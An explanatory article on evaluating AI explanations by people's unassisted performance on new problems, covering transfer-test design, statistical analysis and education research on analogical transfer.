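# Measuring AI explanations by what people can do after reading them

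## What does it mean to judge an explanation by what people can do afterwards?

An AI explanation accompanies an AI system's output and is meant to help a person see why the output is right or how the system arrived at it. It can be a paragraph of reasoning, a highlighted image or a conversation with a tutor. Researchers can judge an explanation by asking readers what they think of it, or by checking whether people make better decisions while they have it. They can also take it away and test how well readers do on a new problem. This tests what psychologists call transfer, which is using what you learned from one set of problems on problems you haven't seen before.

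Suppose a disease affects 1% of people, and a test detects 90% of cases but also gives a false alarm in 9% of healthy people. Someone who tests positive has about a 9% chance of having the disease. Gigerenzer (2011) describes asking 160 gynaecologists for this probability, with breast cancer as the disease, at the start of a training session. Of these, 60% believed it was 80% to 90%, and another 19% believed it was 1%.

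An AI system might explain it using an imagined group of 1,000 people. Ten have the disease, and nine of those ten test positive. Of the 990 healthy people, about 89 also test positive. That makes about 98 positive results, only nine of which are from people who are ill.

### Ratings, assisted performance and transfer

A reader can rate that explanation on, for example, how clear it was or how much it helped. She can also answer the question with the explanation on the screen, which measures assisted performance, or how well people do while the AI system or its explanation is available. Or she can later take an unassisted test, in which she works on a problem she hasn't seen before without the AI system or its explanation.

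Near transfer means solving a new problem that closely resembles the one in the explanation. For example, suppose the disease affects 2% of people, and the test catches 80% of cases and gives false alarms for 5% of healthy people. The same counting gives 16 ill people among 65 positives, or about 25%. Far transfer means solving a problem that shares only the underlying structure, such as one about a spam filter. If 10% of messages are spam, and the filter flags 90% of spam and 5% of ordinary mail, then two thirds of the flagged messages are spam.

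Another far problem is to work out how common the disease would have to be for a positive result to mean a 50% chance of illness. The original test flags ill people ten times as often as healthy ones, so there must be ten healthy people for every ill one, which means the disease must affect one person in eleven. That is again about 9%, so a careful examiner would change the numbers to prevent a reader who remembered only "9%" from getting it right by accident. *Measuring people's covariational reasoning in Bayesian situations* (Steib, Krauss and colleagues, 2023) studies a closely related skill, the ability to see how the answer changes when one of the three given percentages changes.

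These measures can give different results because they require different things of the reader. While the explanation is in view, a reader can score perfectly by copying its answer, "about 9%". Solving the problem with new numbers requires knowing the method, and answering the reversed question requires some understanding of why the method works. Rating the explanation requires only an impression of it.

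Things other than learning affect people's impressions of an explanation. In *The Utility of LLMs in Recommender Systems Explanation Evaluation* (2026), which concerns explanations of product and content recommendations, people gave higher ratings to longer explanations (a rank correlation of 0.46, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one) and to text that was harder to read. Padding the account of the 1,000 people might therefore raise its rating without teaching anyone more. *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations* (2026) reports that people who compared two ways of explaining why a product review looked fake preferred sentences from a language model to highlighted words on all six qualities they rated. This is good evidence of what people prefer, but it doesn't show whether anyone became better at spotting fake reviews.

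Ratings and assisted performance sometimes agree. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), people answered questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test, with an AI system's help. Those who saw only the system's prediction got 48.5% right. Those who also saw an explanation from a language model got 72.5% right, above the system's own 60%, and gave the highest ratings for understanding, clarity and trust. Neither score measures how well these people would do on new LSAT questions without help. Yan and Gašević (2026) raise this concern in *Agentivism*, a proposed theory of learning with AI. They argue that once a system can do part of a task, good performance no longer shows that the learner has learned, and the evidence has to come from what the learner can do with less support or none.

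Researchers sometimes use the word "transfer" even when people still have the explanation in front of them. Hoffrage, Krauss and colleagues (2015), in *Natural frequencies improve Bayesian reasoning in simple and complex inference tasks*, gave people a written explanation of a mammography problem and then harder problems, one of which added a second medical test. Of those who had learned to turn percentages into counts of people, 40% solved the harder problems, compared with about 20% of those who had learned to put the percentages into Bayes's rule, the formula for the same calculation. The researchers describe this as a transfer of learning, but participants kept the instruction sheet beside them, so the result is better described as assisted performance on new problems.

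Even when people no longer have the sheet, an immediate test can miss a difference between teaching methods. Ruscio's *Comparing Bayes's Theorem to Frequency-Based Approaches to Teaching Bayesian Reasoning* describes teaching 113 students to solve a mammogram problem by the formula or by one of several counting methods. All groups did equally well on new problems straight afterwards, but four weeks later the formula group solved fewer. *Explaining success in Bayesian reasoning with the adaptive toolbox and expertise* (Fenwick, Campitelli and Thompson, 2026) reviews an earlier experiment by Sedlmeier and Gigerenzer in which formula learners fell from about 60% correct to about 20% in five weeks, while those who had learned to count held steady. However, formula learners who were offered a reward stayed at about 70%, and some said in interviews that they had practised in between. A delayed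 score therefore depends on both the lesson and what people did after it.

### Learning the task and learning the system

Besides learning the task, which here is working out what a positive result means, a person can learn how the AI system behaves. Imagine a clinic whose system estimates each patient's chance of disease. After reading a few of its explanations, a doctor notices that it starts from the 1% figure for everybody, including patients whose family history puts them at much higher risk. She can now predict that its estimates for those patients will be too low. Another doctor might master the arithmetic without gaining this knowledge of the model, which is useful for deciding when to overrule the system.

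Yang, Folke and Shafto (2022), in *A Psychological Theory of Explainability*, define understanding of an AI system as a match between what the system does with its inputs and what the person believes it does. Their experiment shows that someone can do the system's task well and still predict the system badly. Participants saw 89 photographs and chose which of two labels an image classifier had given each one. One of the two labels was always the true one, but the classifier had got 59 of the photographs wrong. Someone who recognised every object and always picked the true label would have predicted the classifier correctly on only 30 photographs, about a third. Yang and colleagues theorise that people start out roughly like this, expecting the AI to decide as they would, and that a good explanation moves them away from that assumption where it is false.

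A test has to make clear whether it scores knowledge of the task or knowledge of the system. When the system is wrong, someone who has learned the task well disagrees with it, while someone who has learned how the system behaves predicts the error.

### The forms an explanation can take

Many explanations describe how the system uses its inputs. A feature attribution gives each input a score for how much it pushed the output up or down, so a patient might see that her age raised her estimated risk and a clear earlier scan lowered it. Similarly, a saliency map highlights the regions of an image that most influenced the result. Concept-based explanations replace pixels and raw numbers with ideas people recognise, such as "irregular border" in a scan. A contrastive explanation gives the reason the system produced one output and not another. For example, the system flagged this patient but would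 have cleared her if the lump had been smaller.

Language models produce explanations in prose, including rationales, which are written justifications that come with an answer, and reasoning traces, which are the intermediate text a model generates on the way to an answer. Neither is guaranteed to be faithful, meaning that it accurately describes what produced the answer. Faithfulness matters a great deal for learning about the system but much less for learning the task, since a derivation written after the fact can still teach the arithmetic. Readers may not be able to tell whether an explanation is faithful. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026), participants said whether each explanation had helped them understand how the AI reached its answer. Reasoning traces ranked last, with 56.5% of responses calling them helpful. Explanations that a model had generated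 afterwards, independently of the process they appeared to describe, ranked highest.

Other forms of explanation come from teaching. A worked solution shows every step for the learner to study, as the count of 1,000 people above does. In a tutoring dialogue, the learner attempts steps and the system replies with questions, hints and corrections.

### Reading a comparison between groups

A test score after an explanation means little without another score to compare it with. Researchers usually assign people to different materials at random, so that the groups are alike on average in ability and motivation. Any difference in their later scores then comes from either the material or chance.

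*Natural frequency tree- versus conditional probability formula-based training for medical students' estimation* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2024) reports such a trial with 231 South Korean medical students. One of its questions used the same figures of 1%, 90% and 9%. Each student watched a 15-minute video that taught either counting with a tree diagram or using the formula. A month later, those who returned tried two problems from outside medicine, about defective materials and faulty tax returns. The tree group got 75.5% right and the formula group 71.4%.

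Whether four points is a large difference depends on how much students' scores vary, and here they varied widely. The standard deviation, a measure of the typical distance from the average, was about 39 points. Dividing the difference by the standard deviation gives an effect size, here 0.11. If scores followed a bell curve, an effect of that size would move a student from the middle of the formula group to about its 54th percentile. Effect sizes let researchers compare studies that use different tests, although a result can look large merely because the participants were all alike.

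A 95% confidence interval is a range around the measured difference that shows how much chance may have affected it. If a study were repeated many times, 95% of such ranges would contain the true value. The means and standard deviations that Kim and colleagues published imply an interval from about 7 points in favour of the formula to about 16 points in favour of the tree, which falls well short of proving that the videos were equally good. The team calculated that a sample of this size had only a 25% chance of detecting a small effect of 0.2.

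Among students who had not taken a course on the subject, the tree group did better on the non-medical problems (83% to 66%, effect size 0.43). This result is suggestive, but the subgroup is small, and the team changed its analysis plan after registering the trial to look at earlier training.

Both groups in that trial received instruction, so we can't tell from the difference between them how either would compare with people who received none. The result depends on what the comparison group, or comparator, receives. In *How to teach Bayesian reasoning*, Steib, Büchter and colleagues compared four courses with each other and with no course, in a study of 515 law and medical students. They could therefore report that every course improved performance, as well as which one did best.

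### Where the idea comes from

The case for testing explanations on new problems rests on the view that explanations help people generalise, which Lombrozo (2006) argues for in *The structure and function of explanations*. Someone who explains a forest fire by lightning names a cause and also treats the fire as one instance of a pattern, in which the lightning matters but the day of the week does not. People who know which features matter know which new cases to treat alike. In the screening problem, the features that matter are how common the condition is and how often the test flags people with and without it. A reader who sees that the condition need not be a disease is prepared to apply the same reasoning to the spam filter.

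Lombrozo describes an experiment by Rehder in which people received explanations from someone else. Participants learned that an invented kind of animal had some property and judged whether another animal had it too. Without an explanation, they relied on overall resemblance. When the experimenter told them which feature caused the property, they looked for that feature and almost ignored resemblance. Much of the other evidence in Lombrozo's review concerns self-explanation, where learners produce the explanation themselves. The largest and most reliable benefit of self-explanation was on transfer problems. This evidence doesn't establish that people would benefit in the same way from reading a machine's explanation. In *The Role of Explanation in Discovery and Generalization*, Williams and Lombrozo propose that explaining drives learners to look for a unifying pattern. A person who only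 reads an explanation may skip that search.

Ratings still have some value under this view. In *Explanation Is Effective Because It Is Selective*, Lombrozo and Liquin (2023) write that people find explanations more satisfying when the explanations seem to support useful learning, but that these perceptions are imperfect.

In AI research, the idea goes back at least to 1988, when Donald Michie set out a standard called ultra-strong machine learning. Muggleton, Schmid and colleagues summarise the standard in *Ultra-Strong Machine Learning* as requiring a system to improve its own predictions, state what it has learned in symbolic form, and make people perform better after they study its output.

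Later researchers most often cite a broader scheme from Doshi-Velez and Kim's *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (2017). They complained that researchers relied on feeling they would know a good explanation when they saw one, and sorted evaluations by who takes part and how realistic the task is. The most demanding kind has real users do the real task, such as doctors making diagnoses, and compares the system's explanations with those a human would give. A less demanding kind uses lay people and simplified tasks. They might choose the better of two explanations, predict the model's output from an input and an explanation (forward simulation), or say what would have to change for the model to give a different output (counterfactual simulation). The least demanding kind involves no people and scores a formal property, such as how few features a model uses. Doshi-Velez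 and Kim recommended this kind mainly where experiments on people had already shown that the property matters.

Their scheme doesn't separate ratings, assisted performance and transfer. Choosing the better of two explanations is a rating, even though real people do it. Forward simulation with the explanation in view is assisted performance. One of their examples on real tasks is effectively a transfer test, in which researchers judge a system that gives homework hints by how students do on a test afterwards. A report that an explanation passed "human evaluation" therefore leaves out which of the three was measured.

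Doshi-Velez and Kim also left open which easily collected measures predict results on real tasks. *Ultra Strong Machine Learning* (Ai, Langer and colleagues, 2025) describes one discouraging case, in which a pipeline of language models explained a strategy for finding faults in electrical circuits. Other language models, acting as judges, scored these explanations above hand-made templates from earlier work. But people who studied the explanations did no better than people who had learned from examples on their own, either on circuit problems or on related problems about blocked water pipes and searching ordered lists. Short explanations by an expert did help, but only for learners who had started out stronger.

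## How is a transfer test designed and scored?

Suppose a team wants to know which of two AI-written explanations of the screening problem better teaches people to solve such problems on their own. Explanation A is a recipe: multiply the share of people who are ill by the detection rate, multiply the share who are healthy by the false-alarm rate, and divide the first product by the sum of both. Explanation B works through the counts for the 1,000 imagined people and adds that there are so many more healthy people than ill people that even a low false-alarm rate produces more false positives than true ones. Some participants will study A, others will study B, and a comparison group will see only the answers.

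Trattner (2026) sets out a protocol for such trials in *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification*. He wrote it for AI tools that help people judge whether claims are true, but its steps suit the screening problem just as well.

### From the baseline to the delayed test

Participants first solve a few screening problems without help. This baseline shows who could already do the task and lets researchers adjust for differences in starting skill. Researchers should test the problems on other people beforehand and drop any that nearly everyone or almost no one solves, since those can't reveal a difference between explanations. Every group has to take the same baseline, because solving the problems also gives participants practice.

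Subtracting each person's baseline score from her final score can overstate learning, because if the final problems are easier, even people who learned nothing will seem to have improved. To keep an unusually easy set from favouring either stage, Trattner recommends rotating the problems where possible, so that some participants get a given set at the baseline and others get it at the end.

After the baseline, the researchers assign people to groups at random and analyze everyone in their assigned group. Someone who skims explanation A still counts in group A. If they dropped the skimmers, the researchers would be comparing A's diligent readers with everyone in the answer-only group, and diligence alone might account for a higher score.

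The main hazard in the study phase is unequal time. Explanation B takes minutes to work through, while "about 9%" takes seconds to read, so B's readers might do better merely because they spent longer thinking about screening. The team can fix the number of problems and the minutes for everyone, or let the times differ and report the extra time as part of the treatment. It has the same choice with feedback and chances to revise an answer. Trattner also advises researchers to archive the model's version, prompts and outputs, because a live model may explain the same problem differently to different people. If every explanation in the study is correct, the team can't learn from it how people cope with wrong ones.

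Participants can also get through a study phase without thinking much. In *Verification Learning Theory*, Trattner (2026) calls a practice task copyable if someone who trusts the AI can complete it by repeating the AI's answer. In one of his examples, the claim is that a sports drink helps adults who don't exercise regularly, but the only evidence is a trial in trained athletes. The AI correctly answers that the evidence is insufficient, and a learner can copy that. She can't copy the answer to a follow-up question about which change to the trial would alter the verdict. She has to compare the people studied with the people in the claim to see that the trial should be run in adults who don't exercise regularly. Trattner predicts that learning comes from such checking, though so far he has supported this with simulations and earlier research, not with a test of his own. Study designers should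 therefore describe the practice task as carefully as the explanation.

Then the researchers remove the AI system and its explanations, and they have to specify which other resources people can still use. For example, if people have a calculator, the test measures whether they know the method, but otherwise it also measures their arithmetic. Either choice is fine as long as all the groups have the same resources.

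People who take part from home may secretly ask another chatbot for help, and any current one can solve the screening problem. If people in the answer-only group do this more often because they find the test harder, their scores rise and the explanations look less useful than they were. Excluding suspected cheats doesn't fully correct this bias, because they were probably the weaker members of the group, and the average of those who remain is still too high. Trattner asks researchers to record how they checked for outside help and what those checks could have missed. He also warns that excluding people for behavior after assignment can change what the trial estimates, so it belongs in a separate analysis alongside the one that includes everyone.

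The test problems have to be new, or people could answer them from memory without having learned anything. Researchers should at least change the figures, and they should also check for test problems that merely paraphrase a studied one. They also need a scoring rule. The exact answer to the near problem from earlier is 24.6%, and they might accept anything from 23% to 26%. That range excludes the answer of anyone who mistakes the 80% detection rate in the problem for the solution.

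A test given right after the study phase can measure steps that people remember but will soon forget. Trattner's definition of transfer therefore includes a delay, for example 7 to 14 days. A delay of that length doesn't establish that an effect lasts for months. Many researchers would also like an immediate score, but an immediate test gives people extra practice, which may change their scores two weeks later. One solution is to choose at random who takes the immediate test, then compare the explanations two weeks later among people who didn't take it.

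Some people also never return for a delayed test. Suppose both groups would have averaged 50% on it, but a fifth of the explanation group, who would have scored only 20%, found the material tedious and left. The rest average 57.5%, so an explanation that taught nothing appears to raise scores by 7.5 points. This can happen even if both groups have similar dropout rates, because different kinds of people may leave each one. Researchers can report how many people returned from each group and how they compared at baseline, then recalculate the result under several assumptions about how the missing people would have scored.

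### What the transfer effect compares

The transfer effect is the difference in unassisted test scores on new problems between people given an explanation and people given a stated comparator. Trattner defines a more exact version, which he calls the Epistemic Transfer Effect. For a practice condition c and a comparator k, it is

ETE(c, k; τ, d, b, q) = the average, over people i and problems j, of [Yᵢⱼ(c) − Yᵢⱼ(k)]

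Here Yᵢⱼ(c) is 1 if person i would solve problem j after condition c, and 0 otherwise. A person who has gone through one condition can't come to the other fresh, so researchers can't observe both terms for the same person. With random assignment, they can still estimate the average difference by subtracting one group's score from the other's.

The remaining letters stand for choices that the researchers have to state. The delay is τ, and the transfer distance of the problems is d. The resources that people may still use, such as a calculator or web search, are b, and the other tests and feedback they receive during the trial are q. Changing any of these may change the effect, so two trials of the same explanation can have different results without contradicting each other.

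Trattner pairs this with what he calls Tool-Removal Cost, which is how much better people do with the tool than without it after they have finished practising. Researchers measure it by randomly deciding whether the tool is available on each new problem. As he acknowledges, the name is a little misleading, because there can be a difference even if nobody has lost any skill. A calculator gives most people a large advantage at long division whether or not they have forgotten how to do it by hand.

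The order of problems can spoil this measurement. Trattner describes a study in which 552 American adults judged health claims, some of them with an AI system that was always right. In a check after practice, the AI groups had the system for the first four claims but not for the last four. One group's accuracy fell from 88.6% to 69.2% and the other's from 92.1% to 64.3%. Trattner does not treat these drops as Tool-Removal Cost, because people may also have been more tired by the end or have learned something from the assisted claims.

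Trattner's main illustration uses invented figures. Right after practice, having the AI system raises scores by 20 points. After a delay, people who practised with it get 70% right, people who practised without it also get 70%, and people who spent the time on an unrelated activity get 60%. The same 70% score therefore gives a transfer effect of 10 points compared with the unrelated activity and zero compared with practising without the system. The first result means that the AI practice improved people's later judgment. Trattner calls the second "verification on loan", meaning that the tool helps while people have it but leaves them no better off than ordinary practice would have.

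A developer could therefore pick whichever comparator makes the product look best. Comparing an explanation with an unrelated activity shows whether the whole experience taught anything, and almost any sensible lesson should pass. Comparing it with the answer alone isolates what the explanation adds, so the screening trial uses that comparator. For a school or hospital deciding how people should spend an hour, ordinary practice is usually the most informative comparator, and it is harder to beat. A negative result against it would mean that the AI group learned less than it could have, but both groups may still have improved.

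### Grading transfer distance

Researchers have argued for over a century about whether far transfer happens. Barnett and Ceci (2002), in *When and where do we apply what we learn*, blame much of the dispute on comparing unlike things. They classify studies along nine dimensions and consider it misguided to estimate a single effect size for far transfer.

Three of the dimensions concern what people transfer: the kind of skill (such as a fixed procedure or a general principle), the kind of improvement (speed, accuracy or a better approach), and how much people have to remember for themselves. The other six concern the setting: the subject area, place, time elapsed, purpose, social situation and medium. A doctor might study explanation A on a laptop at home and, two weeks later, have to tell a worried patient what a positive result means. Even if the disease and percentages are the same as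 in the lesson, the place, time, purpose, social situation and medium have all changed, so her score on written problems solved alone at a desk may not predict how well she does.

Researchers also disagree about which changes to a problem make it far transfer. In *Fostering clinical reasoning in physiotherapy*, the near-transfer cases described a new patient with a new story but required the treatment that learners had already studied. The far-transfer cases kept the same format but changed both the story and the treatment it required. Trattner instead calls a problem far when people have to apply the same strategy in a different subject area, and intermediate when the subject stays the same but the kind of evidence changes.

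The physiotherapy researchers' rule and Trattner's classify the two far problems from the screening example differently. The spam filter problem needs exactly the calculation that people studied, so it would be near by the physiotherapy rule but far by Trattner's. The reversed problem, about how common the disease would have to be, stays within medicine but requires people to reason backwards, so it is far by the physiotherapy rule and roughly intermediate by Trattner's. A trial that includes both kinds should report their scores separately, because an average would hide whether people had trouble with the new subject or the new procedure.

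The instructions also affect what the test measures. If the spam question comes with the hint "use the method you studied", people only have to apply the method, but if it appears without warning among unrelated puzzles, they first have to notice that the method applies. Trattner's *Verification Learning Theory* distinguishes between using a rule that one is told applies and recognising unprompted that a new case calls for it. Someone who can do the first may well fail at the second, and people outside a study seldom get a hint.

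### Testing readiness to learn

On all of these tests, people have to solve the new problem with what they already know. Bransford and Schwartz, in *Rethinking Transfer* (1999), call this sequestered problem solving, after the practice of keeping juries away from outside information. They accept that such tests measure something real but consider them too blunt to detect early learning. They propose also testing preparation for future learning, which is how well people learn something further when they have the chance.

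Bransford and Schwartz illustrate the difference with a task in which fifth graders and college students drew up plans to save the bald eagle from extinction. Neither group produced a workable plan. But when the researchers asked what they would want to find out, the fifth graders asked how big eagles are and what they eat, while the college students asked about habitats, predators and whether the threats had changed. Bransford and Schwartz take this as a sign that the college students were better prepared to learn about the subject. It is weak evidence by itself, because none of the students went on to study the subject.

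Schwartz and Martin tested the idea properly in a later experiment, described in *Efficiency and Innovation in Transfer* (Schwartz, Bransford and Sears, 2005). Ninth-grade students from 15 classes had to compare achievements measured on different scales, such as a high jump record and a javelin record. Half tried to invent a method, and none found a general one. The rest learned a method from the teacher and practised it. All the students then took a test with a similar problem near the end. For half of each group, an earlier page of the test included a worked example that could help them solve that problem.

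The inventors who received the worked example solved the final problem about twice as often as any of the other three groups. The taught students gained nothing from the example, although nearly everyone who received it followed its steps correctly. Without the example, the inventors did no better than the taught students, so a conventional test would have shown no difference between the two lessons.

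The screening trial could use this design. After the study phase, half of each group would read a short worked example about a patient who takes two tests in a row, and everyone would then try a new two-test problem. If explanation B's readers gained more from the example than A's readers did, B would have prepared them better. The worked example doesn't break the rule against assistance, because the AI explanations are no longer available and the example is the same for every group. In Trattner's notation, it is one of the permitted resources, b.

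The design needs twice as many groups, and the result depends on the page the researchers choose. A very clear worked example might teach everybody and hide the benefit, while a poor one might teach nobody. Which test is better depends on what people will have to do afterwards. A doctor who has to interpret a result during an appointment needs to know the method already. For a medical student with years of courses ahead, being ready to learn the next thing may matter more.

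### Scoring an invented trial

In a hypothetical run of the simple version of the trial, 200 people in each group take the delayed test. Each person attempts five near problems and five far ones, and the groups score as follows.

| What people studied | Near problems solved | Far problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 50% | 30% |
| Explanation A (recipe) | 75% | 32% |
| Explanation B (counting, with reasons) | 68% | 45% |

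On near problems the transfer effect is 25 points for A and 18 for B, so A is better by 7 points. On far problems it is 2 points for A and 15 for B, so B is better by 13. People who memorised the recipe could carry it out on another disease but mostly couldn't adapt it, while some of B's readers could.

B would have the higher average across all the problems, 56.5% against 53.5%, but that result depends on the five-and-five split. If 13 out of every 20 problems were near, the explanations would tie at just under 60%, and with a higher share of near problems A would win. Any overall score depends on the mix of problems, so the team has to decide beforehand which kind people will need to solve.

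The reversal also has to be larger than chance could easily produce. If the same person's results on two problems have a correlation of 0.2, the 95% confidence interval is about 2 to 12 points for A's lead on near problems and about 7 to 19 points for B's lead on far problems. Both intervals exclude zero, so the reversal is fairly convincing for these ten problems.

A reversal in scores between near and far problems isn't enough to show that the better method depends on transfer distance. In *Peer instruction improves comprehension and transfer of physiological concepts*, students who discussed questions with each other got 95% of near problems right, and students who explained the material to themselves got 89%. On far problems, the discussion group got 80% and the self-explanation group got 82%. Yet the analysis found no significant difference between the groups, and its estimate of how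 much the comparison changed with distance was close to zero.

Three groups and two distances give six possible comparisons. If the comparisons were independent and each had a 5% risk of a false positive, the chance of at least one false positive would be about 26%. Trattner advises researchers to name one main comparison in advance or to set a stricter standard for the whole set of comparisons.

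### Separating people from problems

The 200 members of a group produce 2,000 answers between them, but these aren't 2,000 independent pieces of evidence. Some people are good at all the problems, and some problems are hard for everyone. A mixed model handles both facts by giving every person and every problem its own adjustment. Following Trattner's version, the team could write

log odds that person i solves problem j = β₀ + β₁Aᵢ + β₂Bᵢ + β₃Farⱼ + β₄AᵢFarⱼ + β₅BᵢFarⱼ + γBaselineᵢ + uᵢ + vⱼ

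The odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so a 75% chance corresponds to odds of 3. Aᵢ is 1 if person i studied explanation A and 0 otherwise, Bᵢ does the same for explanation B, and Farⱼ is 1 if problem j is far. Since the answer-only group has zeros for both A and B, β₁ and β₂ measure what each explanation adds on near problems, while β₄ and β₅ measure how that benefit changes on far ones. The coefficient on the baseline score is γ. The term uᵢ is how much better or worse person i is than others with the same baseline score, and vⱼ is how much easier or harder problem j is than others at the same distance.

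The invented scores illustrate these coefficients if we ignore uᵢ and vⱼ. Explanation A triples the odds of solving a near problem, from 1 to 3, but multiplies the odds of solving a far one by only 1.1, so β₄ is clearly negative. Explanation B multiplies the near odds by about 2.1 and the far odds by about 1.9, so β₅ is close to zero.

This model still assumes that explanation A helps equally, on the log-odds scale, with every near problem. But the recipe might help a lot with cancer screening and not at all with a problem that gives the share of people who are healthy instead of the share who are ill. With enough problems of each kind, researchers can let an explanation's benefit vary by problem.

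Researchers should convert the results from log odds back into percentages before reporting them. For a transfer effect across a population, Trattner points out that they want the average of people's chances, which can differ from the average of their log odds converted to a percentage. If two people have a 50% and a 98% chance of solving a problem, their average chance is 74%. Averaging their log odds and converting the result gives 87.5%, which is the chance of a hypothetical person halfway between them on the log-odds scale.

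### Why a small difference is not equivalence

Explanation A raised far scores by only 2 points, with a confidence interval from about −3 to +7 points. The result isn't statistically significant, but this doesn't show that A produces no far transfer. Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner (2026) explain in *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results* that a result like this can arise because there is no meaningful difference or because the study was too small or its data too variable to detect one. Here the true effect could be zero, or it could be a 5-point gain that many teachers would welcome.

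Researchers can support a claim of no meaningful difference with an equivalence test. *Equivalence Tests* (Lakens, 2017) describes the usual method, called two one-sided tests. Researchers first choose the smallest effect that would matter, say 5 points in either direction. One test checks whether the data rule out a gain of 5 points or more, and the other checks whether they rule out a loss of 5 points or more. If both succeed at the 5% level, the explanation and its comparator count as equivalent for practical purposes. This is the same as checking that the 90% confidence interval lies entirely between −5 and 5.

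For explanation A's far score, the 90% interval runs from about −2.6 to 6.6, so the test fails. The trial has shown neither that A helps on far problems nor that it makes no meaningful difference. The same data would have passed with limits of 10 points, so the team has to choose the limits before seeing any results.

The health-claims study that Trattner describes was also inconclusive. It compared an AI system that gave its verdict first with one that showed the evidence and asked for a judgment before revealing the verdict. About eight days later, 474 people returned and judged 16 new claims without the AI. The ratio between the two AI groups' odds of a correct judgment was 0.79, with a 95% interval from 0.62 to just above 1, where 1 would mean no difference. An equivalence test with 5-point limits was inconclusive too, so the lack of a significant difference doesn't show that the two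 designs teach equally well.

### How many people a trial needs

A smaller effect takes more people to detect. Suppose the answer-only group would score 60% and the team wants an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 65%, using the usual 5% significance level. If each person solves one problem, the number needed in each group is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.60 × 0.40 + 0.65 × 0.35) ÷ 0.05² ≈ 1,470

The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of detection. The middle bracket measures how much right-or-wrong answers vary at these success rates. The effect size, 0.05, is squared, so halving it roughly quadruples the number of people needed. Detecting a rise from 30% to 45%, like explanation B's on far problems, takes only about 160 people per group.

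Giving each person more problems reduces the number of people needed, but with diminishing returns, because someone who solves one problem is more likely to solve the next. With m problems each and a within-person correlation r, the number needed with one problem each is multiplied by (1 + (m − 1)r) ÷ m. For ten problems and a correlation of 0.2, this factor is 0.28, which reduces 1,470 people to about 410. Twenty problems each would reduce the number to about 350, but at this correlation no number of problems would bring it below about 290, because differences between people remain however precisely the team measures each one.

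Showing that two explanations are equivalent takes slightly more people than detecting a difference. If the true score were 60% with either explanation, the team would need about 460 people per group, each solving ten problems, for an 80% chance of confirming that the scores differ by less than 5 percentage points.

All these figures apply only to the ten problems in the test. Usually the team wants to draw conclusions about screening problems in general, and the choice of problems then adds uncertainty that extra participants can't remove. Suppose an explanation's benefit varies between problems with a standard deviation of 10 points. The average benefit over ten problems then has a standard error of about 3 points from this source alone, and a 5-point effect would be hard to detect. Giving each person ten problems drawn from a pool of 100 reduces that error to 1 point without lengthening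 the test.

Each group needs 410 people who complete the delayed test. If four in five return, the team has to recruit about 513 per group, or roughly 1,540 for the three groups. Trattner cautions that dividing by the expected return rate is only a starting point, because more people may leave than expected. He offers no standard sample size and instead recommends simulating the planned trial with a range of assumptions about people, problems and dropout.

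## What has education research found about explanations that transfer?

Long before AI systems explained anything, psychologists were testing what people could do after studying a problem and its explanation. The results were often disappointing, even when the lesson was simple and people had clearly understood it.

Much of this research uses a puzzle from the psychologist Karl Duncker. A patient has an inoperable stomach tumour. Strong rays would destroy the tumour but also the healthy tissue in their path, while weak rays would affect neither. The solution is to aim several weak rays at the tumour from different directions at once, so that they are strong only where they meet. Only about 10% of students think of this without help.

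In *Analogical Problem Solving*, Gick and Holyoak (1980) gave students a story with the same solution as the ray problem. A general wants to capture a fortress, but the roads to it contain mines that a large force would set off. He splits his army into small groups and sends each down a different road so that they all attack together. All ten students who had the story in front of them and were told to use it found this solution to the ray problem, compared with none of the ten students without a story.

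In another experiment, students memorised the general's story along with two irrelevant ones and then tried the ray problem. Of 12 students who received a hint that one of the stories might help, 11 solved it. Of 15 who received no hint, only three did, and two of those gave partial solutions and said they hadn't considered using the stories. The students without a hint remembered the general's story as well as the others did (both groups recalled about 33 of its 43 statements), but they didn't notice that it applied to the ray problem.

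*Surface and structural similarity in analogical transfer* (Holyoak and Koh, 1987) reports that, across several such experiments, about 30% of students solved the ray problem before a hint and about 75% after one. Since 10% would have solved it without any story, only about 20% seem to have noticed the connection themselves.

People notice a connection more easily when the two problems look alike. Holyoak and Koh tested 21 students whose psychology textbook explained the ray problem. Three to seven days after discussing it in class, they tried to work out how to use lasers to mend the filament in a sealed light bulb, given that a strong laser would crack the glass. Without any hint, 81% thought of using several weak lasers, compared with 10% of students whose textbooks didn't cover the ray problem. Lasers resemble X-rays far more than soldiers do. In a second experiment, Holyoak and Koh found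 that superficial resemblance and shared structure both helped people think of the earlier problem, but structure mattered more for using it once someone had pointed it out.

People can also transfer the wrong lesson. In one version of the general's story, he digs a tunnel under the mines. Eight of the ten students who read it, compared with 43% of the other students, proposed clearing a path to the tumour by surgery or with a tube, although the problem ruled out operating. In a larger experiment, students who read about the general's divided attack also offered fewer other ideas, an average of 1.17 compared with 2.12 for students who read no story. A test that gives credit only for the taught solution would not detect this reduction.

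### What comparing examples adds

In *Schema induction and analogical transfer*, Gick and Holyoak (1983) first tried to improve transfer from a single story by asking students to summarise it, stating the underlying principle for them, or drawing the principle as a diagram. None of these helped much. When students saw the diagram without a story, 7% solved the ray problem before a hint and 60% after it.

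Students who read two relevant stories and described how they were alike solved the ray problem more often than students who had read only one, both before and after the hint. They might, for example, read about the general and about a fire chief who puts out a blaze by having a ring of people throw buckets of water at it all at once. Adding a statement of the principle helped considerably when students had two stories, though it had done little for students with one. Many AI explanations work through one case and then state a general rule, which is close to the combination of one story and a stated principle that had done little for students.

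A second example might help even if people don't compare it with the first. Catrambone and Holyoak (1989), in *Overcoming Contextual Limitations on Problem-Solving Transfer*, tested this by asking only some students to make the comparison. They then varied the delay and the amount of guidance over five experiments.

| What students did before the ray problem | Solved before a hint | Solved in total |
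|---|---|---|
| Read two stories, tested at once | 16% | 74% |
| Compared two stories, tested at once | 47% | 68% |
| Compared two stories, tested after a 30-minute unrelated task | 11% | 71% |
| Compared two stories, tested a week later | 7% | 47% |
| Compared three examples with guidance, tested a week later | 74% | 91% |

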